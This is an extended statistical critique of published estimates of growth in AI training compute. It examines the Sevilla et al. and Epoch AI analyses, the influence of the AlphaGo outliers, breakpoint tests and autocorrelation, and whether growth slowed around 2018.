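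Sevilla and colleagues call the three eras one of their "more speculative contributions". In 2024 Epoch AI applied the 2022 study's rule to newer data and found that the training compute of large-scale models grew 3.7x a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling every 6.4 months. That is much faster than the original study's 2.3x a year, but the new window starts six years earlier, so the result doesn't contradict slower growth after 2016. Epoch AI then replaced the rule with its top-ten definition of frontier models.

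### Removing only the low outliers

Sevilla and colleagues also picked the low outliers by eye before they set the cutoff, a Z-score of −2. They report that the cutoff removed five of the 123 models, but their chart of outliers marks seven. If the scatter were normally distributed, about three models would fall below the cutoff (own calculation). Many of the excluded systems came from fairly new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek.

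Keeping the unusually large models while dropping the unusually small ones is reasonable in a study of the frontier. It is less reasonable when estimating a trend across all important models, because very small systems belong in that trend as much as very large ones. An unusual domain can't justify the difference in treatment either, because the study kept AlphaGo Zero, which plays a board game.

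Removing the five models probably made little difference to the overall growth rate. If they lay 2.8 orders of magnitude below the line and appeared a year after the average date, putting them back would lengthen the doubling time since 2010 from 5.6 to about 5.8 months (own calculation). They could change a fit to a small group of models much more.

### What R² measures

The R² values in the table range from 0.33 to 0.83, and it is tempting to read them as grades for the fits. But R² depends on the length of the window as well as on the scatter of the models:

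R² = b²s² / (b²s² + σ²)

Here b is the slope, s is the standard deviation of the dates and σ is the typical distance of a model from the line. A longer window raises s, and therefore R², even if the models are equally scattered around the line.

For the regular-scale fits, R² is 0.78 for 2010–2022 but only 0.48 for 2016–2022, although the doubling times are almost the same. Halving the spread of dates while keeping the slope and scatter unchanged would reduce R² from 0.78 to 0.47 (own calculation), so the shorter window explains nearly all of the drop.

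A high R² doesn't guarantee a precise growth rate. The fit for 1952–2009 has an R² of 0.77, and the upper end of its interval is nearly twice the lower end. The fit for 2010–2022 has a lower R², 0.70, but the upper end of its interval is only about a quarter above the lower end. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* uses simulated data to show that R² can be close to zero for a correct model with a lot of noise and close to 1 for a completely wrong model.

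It also rises when an analyst splits the models by compute. It is 0.33 for all models from 2016 to 2022, but 0.48 for the regular-scale models and 0.66 for the large-scale ones. This rise doesn't necessarily support two trends, because splitting a single bell-shaped group at 0.76 standard deviations above its mean would by itself halve the scatter in the upper part and reduce it by about a quarter in the lower part (own calculation).

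Stricter selection can raise R² further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a fit with an R² of 0.98, based on 47 frontier models published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in Epoch AI's database. Its doubling time of 5.3 months (4.8x a year) is close to the 5.6 months of the 2022 study. The R² is so high largely because selecting only models near the top limits scatter.

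### Games, and slopes that may be zero

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted separate trends for different domains from 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models (95% CI 5.1 to 7.4) and every 4.8 months for language models (4.1 to 6.2). For 13 game-playing systems, the estimated doubling time was 4.5 months, with a strange interval of −4.1 to 35.5.

The data are very scattered, even without the low outliers, several of which were game-playing systems. The game-playing systems include both flagship projects of large companies and much smaller academic work, and Sevilla and colleagues suggest that different games may be different domains. They concluded that these systems had no consistent trend.

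Converting the slopes of the bootstrap resamples, some of them negative, to doubling times puts them in the wrong order:

| Slope, in OOM a year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 361 |
| −0.01 | −361 |
| −0.88 | −4.1 |

Slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 are nearly identical, but sorting by doubling time puts them at opposite ends of the list. Cutting 2.5% from each end then removes the resamples with almost no growth.

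The remaining interval wrongly excludes very long doubling times, which are consistent with the data. It also wrongly includes a doubling time of one month, which would require a slope of 3.6 OOM a year, more than three times the upper limit for the slope. The interval for the slope, 0.0 to 1.1 OOM a year, avoids both problems and implies a doubling time of at least 3.3 months, with no upper limit (own calculation).

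The same difficulty arises with other ratios whose denominator may be zero. *Ratios* (2007) discusses a theorem by Gleser and Hwang (1987), which shows that if a method always gives finite limits for such a ratio, its true confidence level can fall arbitrarily far from the stated one. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) develops exact alternatives, including a bootstrap version. Doubling times don't need such methods because only the denominator is uncertain, so one can calculate the interval for the slope and convert its two ends, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* does.

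The problem is milder for the large-scale models, whose slope is positive but small. With 16 models the upper limit of the doubling time is 17.1 months, and with 19 it is 25.6. The loss of precision is smaller than it looks, because the corresponding slopes are 0.21 and 0.14 OOM a year, or growth of 1.6x and 1.4x a year (own calculation).

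## Two AlphaGo models: how outliers change the trend

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master beat leading Go professionals online in January 2017, and its AlphaGo Zero, published that October, learned the game without any human examples. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* described them as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times the compute of any predecessor. Leaving them out changes the estimated growth rate by less than 1% or by 25%, depending on the curve fitted to the data. Epoch AI's current table puts both models below 10²¹ FLOP, so it is unclear whether they were outliers.

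### Residual, leverage and influence

A model's residual is its vertical distance from the fitted line. Its leverage is a measure of how strongly its date allows it to pull the line. For a straight line,

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

Leverage is lowest at the average date and does not depend on compute at all. Influence is the change in the estimate when an analyst removes the model and fits the line again. For the slope, it is

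slope with the model − slope without it = (t − t̄) · residual / [(1 − leverage) · Σ(t − t̄)²]

A model therefore changes the slope only if it has both a residual and some distance from the average date. In the six-system example, GNMT has the largest residual, +1.06 OOM, but a leverage of only 0.18. Removing it raises the slope from 0.69 to 0.71 OOM a year, or from 4.9x to 5.2x a year. AlexNet's residual is less than a third as large, but its leverage is 0.54, and removing it lowers the slope to 0.64 OOM a year, or 4.4x (own calculations).

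AlphaGo Zero appeared two weeks after the average date of those six systems. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, it would lie 1.8 OOM above the line, farther from it than any of them. Adding it leaves the slope at 0.69, raises the whole line by a factor of 1.8 and increases the standard error of the slope by half (own calculation). An outlier in the middle of the window can make the estimated growth rate less certain without changing it.

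### Records with and without AlphaGo

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to record-setting models, meaning models that used more training compute than any before them. They fitted the last period twice, with and without the two AlphaGo models. The intervals below are as printed in the paper.

| Period | AlphaGo Master and Zero | Number of models | Doubling time in months (95% CI) | R² |
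|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | not yet published | 7 | 7.2 (3.1 to 11.9) | 0.81 |
| 2016–2022 | included | 7 | 8.5 (2.3 to 19.3) | 0.66 |
| 2016–2022 | excluded | 9 | 7.5 (6.1 to 7.1) | 0.93 |

The labels are correct: the number of record-setting models rises from seven to nine when the two AlphaGo models are left out. The paper's chart of record-setting models, which excludes both, shows 26 models, with 10 from before 2009, 7 from 2009 to 2016 and 9 from later years. Both AlphaGo models had set records, so removing them leaves five, but four models that used less compute than AlphaGo then become records. On Epoch AI's current list, one such model would be T5-11B, a Google language model from October 2019.

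The two samples therefore differ by six models, so the change from 8.5 to 7.5 months is not due only to AlphaGo. Any sample of records has this problem, because removing one record can make other models qualify as records.

The paper's text gives "a one-year doubling time" for growth with the AlphaGo models included, but the table gives 8.5 months. The table is more likely to be right. Its fitted line rises from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about eight doublings. These would take 5.6 years at 8.5 months each, which roughly matches the window, but eight years at one year each (own calculation).

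The interval in the last row must be wrong, since its upper limit of 7.1 months is below both the estimate and the bootstrap median of 7.6. The paper also gives an interval for the slope, 0.3 to 0.6 OOM a year. Allowing for rounding, the lower limit of 0.3 corresponds to a doubling time of 10 to 14 months, so the correct upper limit for the doubling time is probably in that range. This reconstruction is rough, because the slope and doubling-time limits in the row above do not match either. The lower limit for the slope there is also 0.3, but the upper limit of 19.3 months for the doubling time implies 0.19 (own calculations).

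Removing the two AlphaGo models changes the uncertainty more than the estimate. With them, the upper limit for the slope is 1.6 OOM a year, or 40x, and without them it is 0.6, or 4x. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that without the two models, records had grown about as fast after 2016 as before. But the earlier interval, 3.1 to 11.9 months, also contains the 8.5 months found with them, so these fits cannot show whether growth slowed. The team cautioned against regressions on record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the results.

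### Straight and broken lines

In 2024 Epoch AI made a similar comparison for its top-ten frontier models. It fitted four curves to models published between 2010 and May 2024: a straight line, a kinked line whose slope changes at a breakpoint, a broken line that can also jump there, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. The hyperbolic curve fitted much worse than the straight line, with or without the AlphaGo models, so the table omits it. For the kinked and broken lines, the table shows the growth rate after the breakpoint, with intervals that Epoch AI labels as 90%. A lower BIC is better, but scores are only comparable within a column.

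| Curve | With both AlphaGo models | BIC | Without them | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.26x a year (4.86 to 5.69) | 239.3 | 5.30x a year (4.90 to 5.73) | 222.4 |
| Kinked | 3.33x a year (2.78 to 4.12) | 201.4 | 4.17x a year (3.58 to 4.86) | 201.5 |
| With a jump | 4.35x a year (3.71 to 5.34) | 195.1 | 4.82x a year (3.80 to 5.99) | 203.2 |

The straight line has a doubling time of 5.0 months with or without the AlphaGo models. After the break in the kinked line, compute doubles every 6.9 months with them (3.33x a year) and every 5.8 months without them (4.17x a year). Over five years, these rates multiply compute by about 410 and 1,260, respectively (own calculations).

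A small example shows why the kinked line is so much more sensitive. Suppose there are eleven models, one per year, all exactly on a trend of 5x a year except the sixth, which used ten times as much compute. A straight line fitted to all eleven still shows growth of 5x a year, because the outlier is at the average date and only lifts the line. A kinked line with its break in the sixth year shows growth of 6.2x a year before the break and 4.0x after it (own calculation). The outlier is now at an end of both segments, where it has the most effect on their slopes. It lifts the point where they meet, which steepens the first segment and flattens the second.

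Two outliers at the break can also hide each other's influence, so an analyst who checks them one at a time can badly underestimate their combined effect. With a second outlier in the sixth year, estimated growth after the break falls to 3.6x. Removing either outlier raises the estimate only to 4.0x, but removing both restores the true rate of 5x (own calculation).

Excluding the two AlphaGo models also weakens the evidence for a slowdown, though it remains strong. The kinked line beats the straight one by 21 BIC points without them, compared with 38 with them. The date of the break also becomes much less certain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019 instead of December 2016 to January 2018.

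If the fitted line can jump at the break, outliers just before the break affect only the first segment. With the AlphaGo models included, Epoch AI's best date for a jump is June 2018, after both had appeared, and the recent growth rate is 4.35x. The fit without them gives 4.82x. The remaining difference presumably comes from that fit's slightly later break, or from other models that enter the top ten when the AlphaGo models are removed.

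Epoch AI's main text says that the best fit with the AlphaGo models included is the kinked line, with recent growth of 3.3x. But according to its results table and a footnote, the line with a jump fits better. Choosing the curve with the lower BIC in each case gives growth of 4.35x with the two models and 4.17x without them, so most of the difference disappears, and including the models raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Excluding them raises the estimate from 3.3x to 4.2x only if the analyst has already ruled out a jump.

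### Whether to leave them out

Epoch AI excluded the two models from its preferred fit because they were not typical of modern machine learning. They learned to play a game, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data.

This was an extreme case. The final version of AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, each requiring a pass through its network. One pass takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At about 200 moves per game, the games took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind used positions from these games to adjust the network, in 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. At three times the compute of a single pass per position, this took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.2% of the total (own calculations). In a language model like GPT-3, by contrast, nearly all the training compute goes into processing existing text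 and adjusting the parameters.

The argument for keeping the two AlphaGo models is that they are among the largest training runs, which the study is meant to measure. DeepMind did use the chips, whatever the computation was for. Epoch AI's reason for excluding them also applies to AlphaStar and to OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Both learned from simulated games too, but Epoch AI removed only the two AlphaGo models. It also excluded them because they "single-handedly warp the trend". That is a good reason to show the result without them, but a poor reason to prefer that result, because the choice of data would then depend on the trend it produces.

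Analysts could avoid this by setting a rule for which systems to include before they fit the trend, such as leaving out every system that used more than half its compute to generate data. Such a rule would matter more now than in 2024 because developers increasingly train language models on text that the models generate themselves.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from the time of the higher AlphaGo figures, describes a field for excluding models from statistical analysis. The field was typically used to drop the smaller members of a model family, so it wouldn't have settled whether to exclude the AlphaGo models. The guide also told reviewers to check whether a model used much more or less compute than others of the same year. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it will catch errors that put a model far from the trend more often than errors that leave it close, so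 the database may show less scatter than there really is.

### Regression methods that limit outliers

Robust regression is a compromise between least squares, which gives large residuals a lot of weight by squaring them, and removing a model, which gives it no weight. It also offers some protection against wrong compute figures, which an analyst can't always tell apart from correct figures for unusual models.

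Theil–Sen regression calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the median. Eleven models form 55 pairs. If ten lie exactly on a trend of 5x a year and the last one is 100 times too high, least squares gives 6.2x. But 45 of the pairs still have a slope of 5x, so the median is also 5x (own calculation). If a share p of the models is wrong, about (1 − p)² of the pairs are unaffected, which is more than half until p reaches 29%. However, the method fits a single straight line, and the AlphaGo models hardly affected single-line fits anyway.

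Huber regression can also fit a kinked line. It squares residuals up to a threshold k and lets the penalty grow only in proportion to the residual beyond it:

penalty = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k·|r| − k²/2 otherwise

Once a model's distance from the trend line exceeds the threshold k, its effect on the fitted line stops growing with distance. The analyst still has to choose k, and a model at the end of the time window still has more leverage than one in the middle.

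Median regression minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. In the kinked example with one outlier, it gives exactly 5x a year on both sides of the break, because ten of the eleven models lie on that trend (own calculation). Median regression is one form of quantile regression, which can also fit a line for other percentiles. For the 90th percentile, it gives residuals above the line nine times the weight of those below, so about a tenth of the models lie above the line.

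A 90th-percentile line is an attractive way to track the frontier because it doesn't require a list of the ten largest models. AlphaGo Zero would have the same effect on the line whether it was ten or a thousand times above it. But the line would also depend on how many small models the database contains. If curators added many small models from recent years and few from earlier ones, the line would flatten even if the largest runs had not changed.

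### The current AlphaGo figures

Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 to 320 times lower than two earlier figures (own calculation). OpenAI's figure was 1.6 × 10²³, and the comparison with GPT-3 that Sevilla and colleagues report implies about 2.1 × 10²³. The table lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least 290 times lower than Epoch AI's previous figure, which was above 10²³.

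The figures must have changed after Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which still treated both models as unusually large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation has three entries from June 2024 to July 2025, none of which mentions AlphaGo. Ordinary error correction is unlikely to explain the change, which is about ten times larger than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its least certain estimates.

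The calculation above suggests another reason, which is that the current figure probably leaves out the simulated games. Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's network took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the current figure, while the games took about as much as the older estimates. Epoch AI has not confirmed this omission, but its methods allow it. It uses the training compute the developer reported, or calculates it from chip-hours or from the updates to the network. The two calculations differ by 9% for Llama 2-70B, but by a factor of about 500 for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, and its standard formula covers only the passes used to adjust the network.

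The *Epoch Database Guide* has the same wording, so the definition is not new. Someone may simply have recalculated these two entries by the preferred method. Even if so, the larger figure is still a better measure of the compute used in a whole training run, because AlphaGo Zero's only data came from the games it played.

The current list may also mix the two ways of counting. It puts AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, between Lyzhov's estimate from total chip time and a reader's lower estimate. This suggests that the figure includes the compute used for simulating games, although AlphaStar's learning updates may simply have taken a larger share of its compute.

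On the current figures, neither AlphaGo model set a record. GNMT had used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a year earlier, and AlphaGo Lee, an older version of the Go program, had used 1.9 × 10²¹. AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth by training compute at its release, and AlphaGo Master, which the table now dates to October 2017, would have ranked tenth (own calculation). Both would still count as frontier models, but neither would have a large positive residual. A kinked fit that included them would probably give a recent growth rate much closer to 4.2x than to 3.3x. Epoch AI's published comparison uses the older figures.

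The effect on the two early estimates would be even larger. Compute would have doubled every 5.8 months instead of every 3.35 from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and every 3.5 months instead of every 33 from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 (own calculations). Counting one model's simulated games differently would be enough to turn the apparent slowdown after 2017 into an acceleration.

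## Did growth at the frontier slow around 2018? Finding breakpoints

In December 2023 Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, reported that the compute of the largest training runs was growing more slowly than it had for most of the 2010s. In 2024 Epoch AI found the same for the top-ten frontier models in its data and dated the change to January 2018. Both analyses give fairly strong evidence against a single growth rate since 2010. It is harder to tell whether growth then settled at a lower rate, because a one-time jump in the trend fits Epoch AI's data almost as well as a lasting slowdown.

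### Lohn's rule for leading models

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used Epoch AI's data but kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described this rule as covering models "within 10%" of the record, which sounds much stricter than it was. A kinked line had a BIC score 32 points lower, and therefore better, than a straight line. Lohn counted a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence.

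The rule makes every record a threshold for later models, so it is sensitive to outliers, as Epoch AI points out. By the old compute figures, AlphaGo Zero raised the threshold to about 2 × 10²² FLOP in October 2017, three times the compute of GNMT, the largest run of the year before (own calculation). A threshold that stays fixed while compute grows flattens the fitted line, so part of the slowdown Lohn reports may come from the selection rule.

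Lohn added that compute might still be growing smoothly across all models, and that testing this would require a dataset representative of all of them.

### Four curves and one score

Epoch AI's article gives no equations for its four curves, but their usual forms are as follows, with y for log₁₀ of compute, t for the publication date and τ for the date of the break:

- Straight line: y = a + b·t
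- Kinked line: y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)
- Line with a jump: y = a + b·t + j·S + d·max(0, t − τ), where S is 0 before the break and 1 after it
- Hyperbolic curve: y = a − c·log₁₀(T − t)

The slope is b before the break and b + d after it, and j is the size of the jump in orders of magnitude. On the hyperbolic curve, compute would become infinite at date T.

A kinked line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, since d can be zero. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for extra parameters. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, give the formula for the BIC:

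BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best version of the curve. If the errors are normally distributed, this reduces to the following, apart from a constant:

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + k·ln(n)

SSR is the sum of the squared distances from the curve.

For the frontier models without AlphaGo, Epoch AI's scores and p-values together imply that it used a sample of 96 models and counted three extra parameters for the kink. Each parameter carries a penalty of ln(96), or 4.6 points, for a total of 13.7. The kink reduces the squared error by 30%, which improves the score by 34.6 points, so the kinked line has a net advantage of 20.9 points (own calculations). A plain count gives only two extra parameters, d and τ, so Epoch AI penalised the kink more heavily than it had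 to. By the rule of thumb in *The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021), a difference below 2 is not worth mentioning, and one above 10 is very strong evidence.

Lohn also used the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter by 2 points instead of ln(n), and reported a "one in fifty million chance" that the straight line was better. That number is a ratio of how well the two lines explain the data after the penalty, not the probability that either is true. Combined with the BIC difference of 32, it implies a sample of only about 40 models, if Lohn counted two extra parameters (own calculation).

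### Searching for the date

To find the break date, Epoch AI fitted the kinked line at each candidate date, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten models on either side, and kept the date with the lowest BIC. It did the same for the line with a jump. It then repeated the search on 1,000 bootstrap resamples to get intervals for the break date and the later growth rate.

As a second check, Epoch AI used 10-fold cross-validation. This method divides the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them and measures the squared error on the tenth, repeating until each group has been held out once. A curve that merely fits the noise in its own sample will predict the held-out models badly.

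The table shows both criteria for frontier models without AlphaGo and for all notable models. A negative BIC difference favours the curve over the straight line.

| Models | Curve | BIC difference | Resamples in which it beat the straight line | Cross-validation error | Growth a year after the break (doubling time) | Break date (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Straight | 0 | – | 0.53 | 5.30x (5.0 months), no break | – |
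| Frontier | Kinked | −20.9 | 100% | 0.51 | 4.17x (5.8 months) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| Frontier | With a jump | −19.2 | 100% | 0.54 | 4.82x (5.3 months) | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to Jun 2020) |
| Frontier | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0% | 0.76 | – | – |
| Notable | Straight | 0 | – | 3.27 | 4.14x (5.9 months), no break | – |
| Notable | Kinked | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.55x (4.9 months) | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
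| Notable | With a jump | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.58x (5.5 months) | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Notable | Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | – | – |

For frontier models, the BIC clearly favours a break, but cross-validation barely does. The cross-validation errors are in squared orders of magnitude, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of 5.3 with the straight line and 5.2 with the kinked line. The line with a jump predicted slightly worse than the straight line.

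This is surprising, because with 96 models and a curve that has only a few parameters, a 30% improvement within the sample should mostly carry over to held-out models. One possible reason is how Epoch AI formed the ten groups, which its article doesn't describe. If each group was a block of consecutive models, the first and last blocks test how well a curve extrapolates, and a kinked line has fewer models than a straight line from which to estimate its slope at either end. Cross-validation would then be a better test of whether the bend helps predict what comes next than of whether the trend bent in the past.

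Epoch AI handled such conflicts differently in different cases. For Google DeepMind's top models, the BIC favoured a kink over a straight line by 26 points and a jump by 34, but cross-validation error rose from 1.37 for the straight line to 1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the jump. Epoch AI kept the straight line for these models. For the frontier, it adopted the kink, which improved cross-validation error by 4%.

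The notable models show no robust break. With the best kink, growth speeds up from December 2018, the same year the frontier appears to slow down. The data constrain this kink very little. Growth after the break could be anywhere from 3.9x to 107,494x a year, because in some resamples the chosen break leaves only a handful of recent models to determine the slope. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. On Lohn's question about models in general, this sample gives no sign of a slowdown, though notable models are hardly representative of all AI models either.

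The hyperbolic curve's poor score is partly suspect. The curve above is almost straight if the date T is far enough in the future, so its best fit should score at most 4.6 points worse than the straight line, which is the penalty for one extra parameter, but it scores 39 points worse. If Epoch AI used this form, either its fitting routine stopped early or Epoch AI restricted T. The hyperbola would still score worse than the kinked line, because it can only accelerate and so can't describe a slowdown.

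Epoch AI also varied the size of the frontier from the top five models to the top 20. Growth over the whole period stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year (doubling times of 5.1 and 4.9 months), and BIC differences of 38 to 53 points favoured a jump. These differences are much larger than the 19 points in the table and close to the result with AlphaGo included, so the check probably used the sample with the two outliers. It shows that the cutoff of ten matters little, but it doesn't show that the weaker result without AlphaGo would be equally stable.

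### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Epoch AI used a chi-squared test to check whether each curve fits the data better than a straight line by more than chance would explain. For the kinked line, the p-value is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the true trend were straight with random scatter, an improvement this large would appear in about one in seven million samples.

The usual chi-squared test assumes that the analyst chose the break date beforehand. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of such tests, notes the chi-squared result for a fixed change-point and lists separate theory for unknown ones. Testing many dates makes a false positive more likely. If an analyst tested ten dates at the 5% level and the tests were independent, at least one would indicate a break in about 40% of samples that have none (own calculation). Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly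 the same data, so the real error rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

If there is no break, d is zero and every date τ gives the same straight line, so τ has no meaning. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, point out that the classical theory behind the standard tests fails in this situation, and they derive tests suited to it. The common solution is to calculate the test statistic at every admissible date and compare the largest value with what the same kind of search would find in data without a break.

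The statistician Robert Davies found a convenient upper bound for the p-value in 1987, and Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the approach to linear models with unknown error variance. Astronomers use the 1987 test too: *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applies it to decide whether the brightness of pulsating stars follows one line or two. In its two-sided form, the bound is

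p ≤ 2·Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(2π)

M is the largest absolute value of the test statistic, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and V is the sum of the absolute changes in the statistic from one candidate date to the next. The first term is the ordinary p-value for a fixed date, and the second accounts for searching over many dates.

For Epoch AI's frontier models, M is about 5.9, the square root of the 34.6-point improvement. If the breakpoint's date were fixed in advance, the p-value would be 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the statistic rises from zero to a single peak and falls back to zero, V equals 2M and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 36 times higher (own calculations). This matches Epoch AI's own p-value exactly because, when V = 2M, the bound has the same formula as a chi-squared test with three extra parameters. The third parameter that Epoch AI counted therefore happens to correct for the search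 over dates. A chi-squared test with one extra parameter would have been far too lenient, but the frontier result remains significant even after a generous correction.

Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, review the methods that economists use for the same problem. Donald Andrews developed a version of the maximum test for one unknown break in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Boldea and Hall recommend getting the critical values from a bootstrap that assumes no break:

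1. Fit a single line to the whole sample and calculate the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number, for example +1 or −1, and add the results back to the line.
3. Search this artificial dataset for its best break and record the test statistic.
4. Repeat 400 or 1,000 times, and see how often the artificial data give a larger statistic than the real data.

Epoch AI instead resampled the actual models, which keeps any bend in the original sample. This is a reasonable way to get an interval for the break date, but it is a weaker test of whether the break is real, because a bend that arose by chance would also reappear in many of the resamples.

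The BIC can also penalize breaks too little. One modified version penalizes a break date three times as much as an ordinary coefficient. The penalty would then be 4 ln(n) for the kink and 5 ln(n) for the jump, compared with Epoch AI's 3 ln(n) and 4 ln(n). The BIC lead over the straight line would shrink from 20.9 to 16.4 points for the kink and from 19.2 to 14.6 for the jump (own calculation). Both are still above the threshold for very strong evidence.

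### Successive models are not independent

All these calculations treat each model as independent evidence. But one company often trains several large models on the same cluster, and rivals with similar budgets buy the same generation of chips. Some entries share most of their compute, as PaLM and its descendants do. If these links make successive models deviate from the trend in similar ways, a run of high or low points can look like a change of slope.

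Grantham and colleagues discuss a well-studied example from climate research, an apparent surge in global warming after the change of trend in 1974. The temperatures of successive years are correlated, with an estimated coefficient of about 0.53. Once researchers allow for this correlation, the surge is no longer statistically significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

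The table below shows roughly how such a correlation would affect the evidence for a kink in 2018. It assumes that the correlation between models fades by the same factor at each step, and it reduces the number of independent models accordingly. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Correlation between successive models | Equivalent number of independent models | BIC lead of the kinked line |
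|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20.9 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 52 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1.1 |

If the residuals for successive frontier models were as correlated as those in the temperature record, the evidence for a break would disappear. Epoch AI's article gives no estimate of this correlation. It is probably lower than 0.5, since neighbouring models on the list often come from different companies, but even a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the evidence from very strong to strong. Plotting each residual against the previous one would resolve much of this uncertainty.

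More data do not necessarily prevent false breaks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, analyses errors whose correlation fades very slowly. With such errors, the improvement in fit from adding a false break grows faster with sample size than the BIC's ln(n) penalty, so in large samples the BIC selects breaks that do not exist.

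The fact that the kink was preferred in all 1,000 resamples also adds little support for it, because drawing models one at a time breaks up any runs of similar errors. Friedrich, Beutner and colleagues (2019) make this objection to earlier work on greenhouse gases in *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane*, and use a bootstrap that carries part of each random disturbance over to the next observation.

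### A bend or a jump

Even if the trend did break, the estimate of current growth depends on whether the break is modeled as a kink or a jump. With AlphaGo excluded, the kink model's BIC is better by only 1.7 points, too little to choose between them. The jump model's faster growth after the break would produce about twice as much compute over five years as the kink model's (own calculation).

A kink means that growth slowed and stayed slower, whereas a jump means that the level of compute shifted once, after which growth may have continued much as before. The interval for growth after the jump, 3.8x to 6.0x (doubling times of 6.2 and 4.6 months), includes the straight line's 5.3x, so if there was a jump, there may have been no lasting slowdown.

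Friedrich and colleagues require the two segments of their ethane trend to meet, because the amount of a gas in the atmosphere does not jump suddenly. But a company can decide to spend ten times as much on its next AI model, and the 2022 study suggested that something like this happened around 2016. There is therefore no good reason to rule out a jump in training compute in advance.

A separate Epoch AI analysis, which fitted a line only to top-ten models from 2018 onwards, also supports the lower rate. Such a line doesn't have to meet an earlier trend, so it resembles the second segment of the curve with a jump, yet it gave 4.17x a year, with the middle 80% of resamples between 3.74x and 4.62x (doubling times of 6.3 and 5.4 months). The result was similar for the top five and top 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. This makes a rate slightly above 4x more credible for the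 years after 2018, but it cannot show that growth was faster before then. Epoch AI's break table omits the rate before 2018. The nearest published figure is 6.9x a year (a doubling every 4.3 months) for frontier models up to June 2020, a period that includes two years after the supposed break.

The 2024 article labels its intervals inconsistently. In the main text, the range for growth after 2018, 3.6x to 4.9x, is a 90% interval, but the range for the date of the break, October 2016 to August 2019, is an 80% interval. The appendix introduces its quantiles as 80% intervals but labels the columns 90%. For top language models since 2020, the range of 3.1x to 7.3x is labelled a 90% interval in the text and an 80% interval in the summary table.

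The 90% label is probably right, because Epoch AI's printed interval for notable models, 3.67x to 4.62x, is closer to what the standard-error formula gives at 90% (about 3.7x to 4.6x) than at 80% (about 3.8x to 4.5x). This assumes the models' dates are as spread out as in the later version of the database. If the frontier interval were an 80% one, the 90% interval would be roughly 3.4x to 5.1x (own calculations).

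### Catching up with hardware, or diminishing returns

Epoch AI suggests that the slowdown came from the end of a "compute overhang", but is not confident in this explanation. In this account, researchers before 2018 used much less compute than was available, so once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly on small clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build.

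Its breakdown of growth since 2018 is compatible with this explanation. The number of chips per training run grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x, doubling every 16, 20 and 24 months respectively. All three take money or time to increase, so there was no large reserve of idle hardware left to use. But testing the explanation would require the same breakdown for the years before 2018, to see whether the number of chips grew faster then.

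Lohn's explanation was that larger models were becoming poor value. Lohn used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems to calculate that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of them, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. Companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending, and users of the model repository Hugging Face mostly downloaded small models. If Lohn is right, growth should keep slowing as costs rise.

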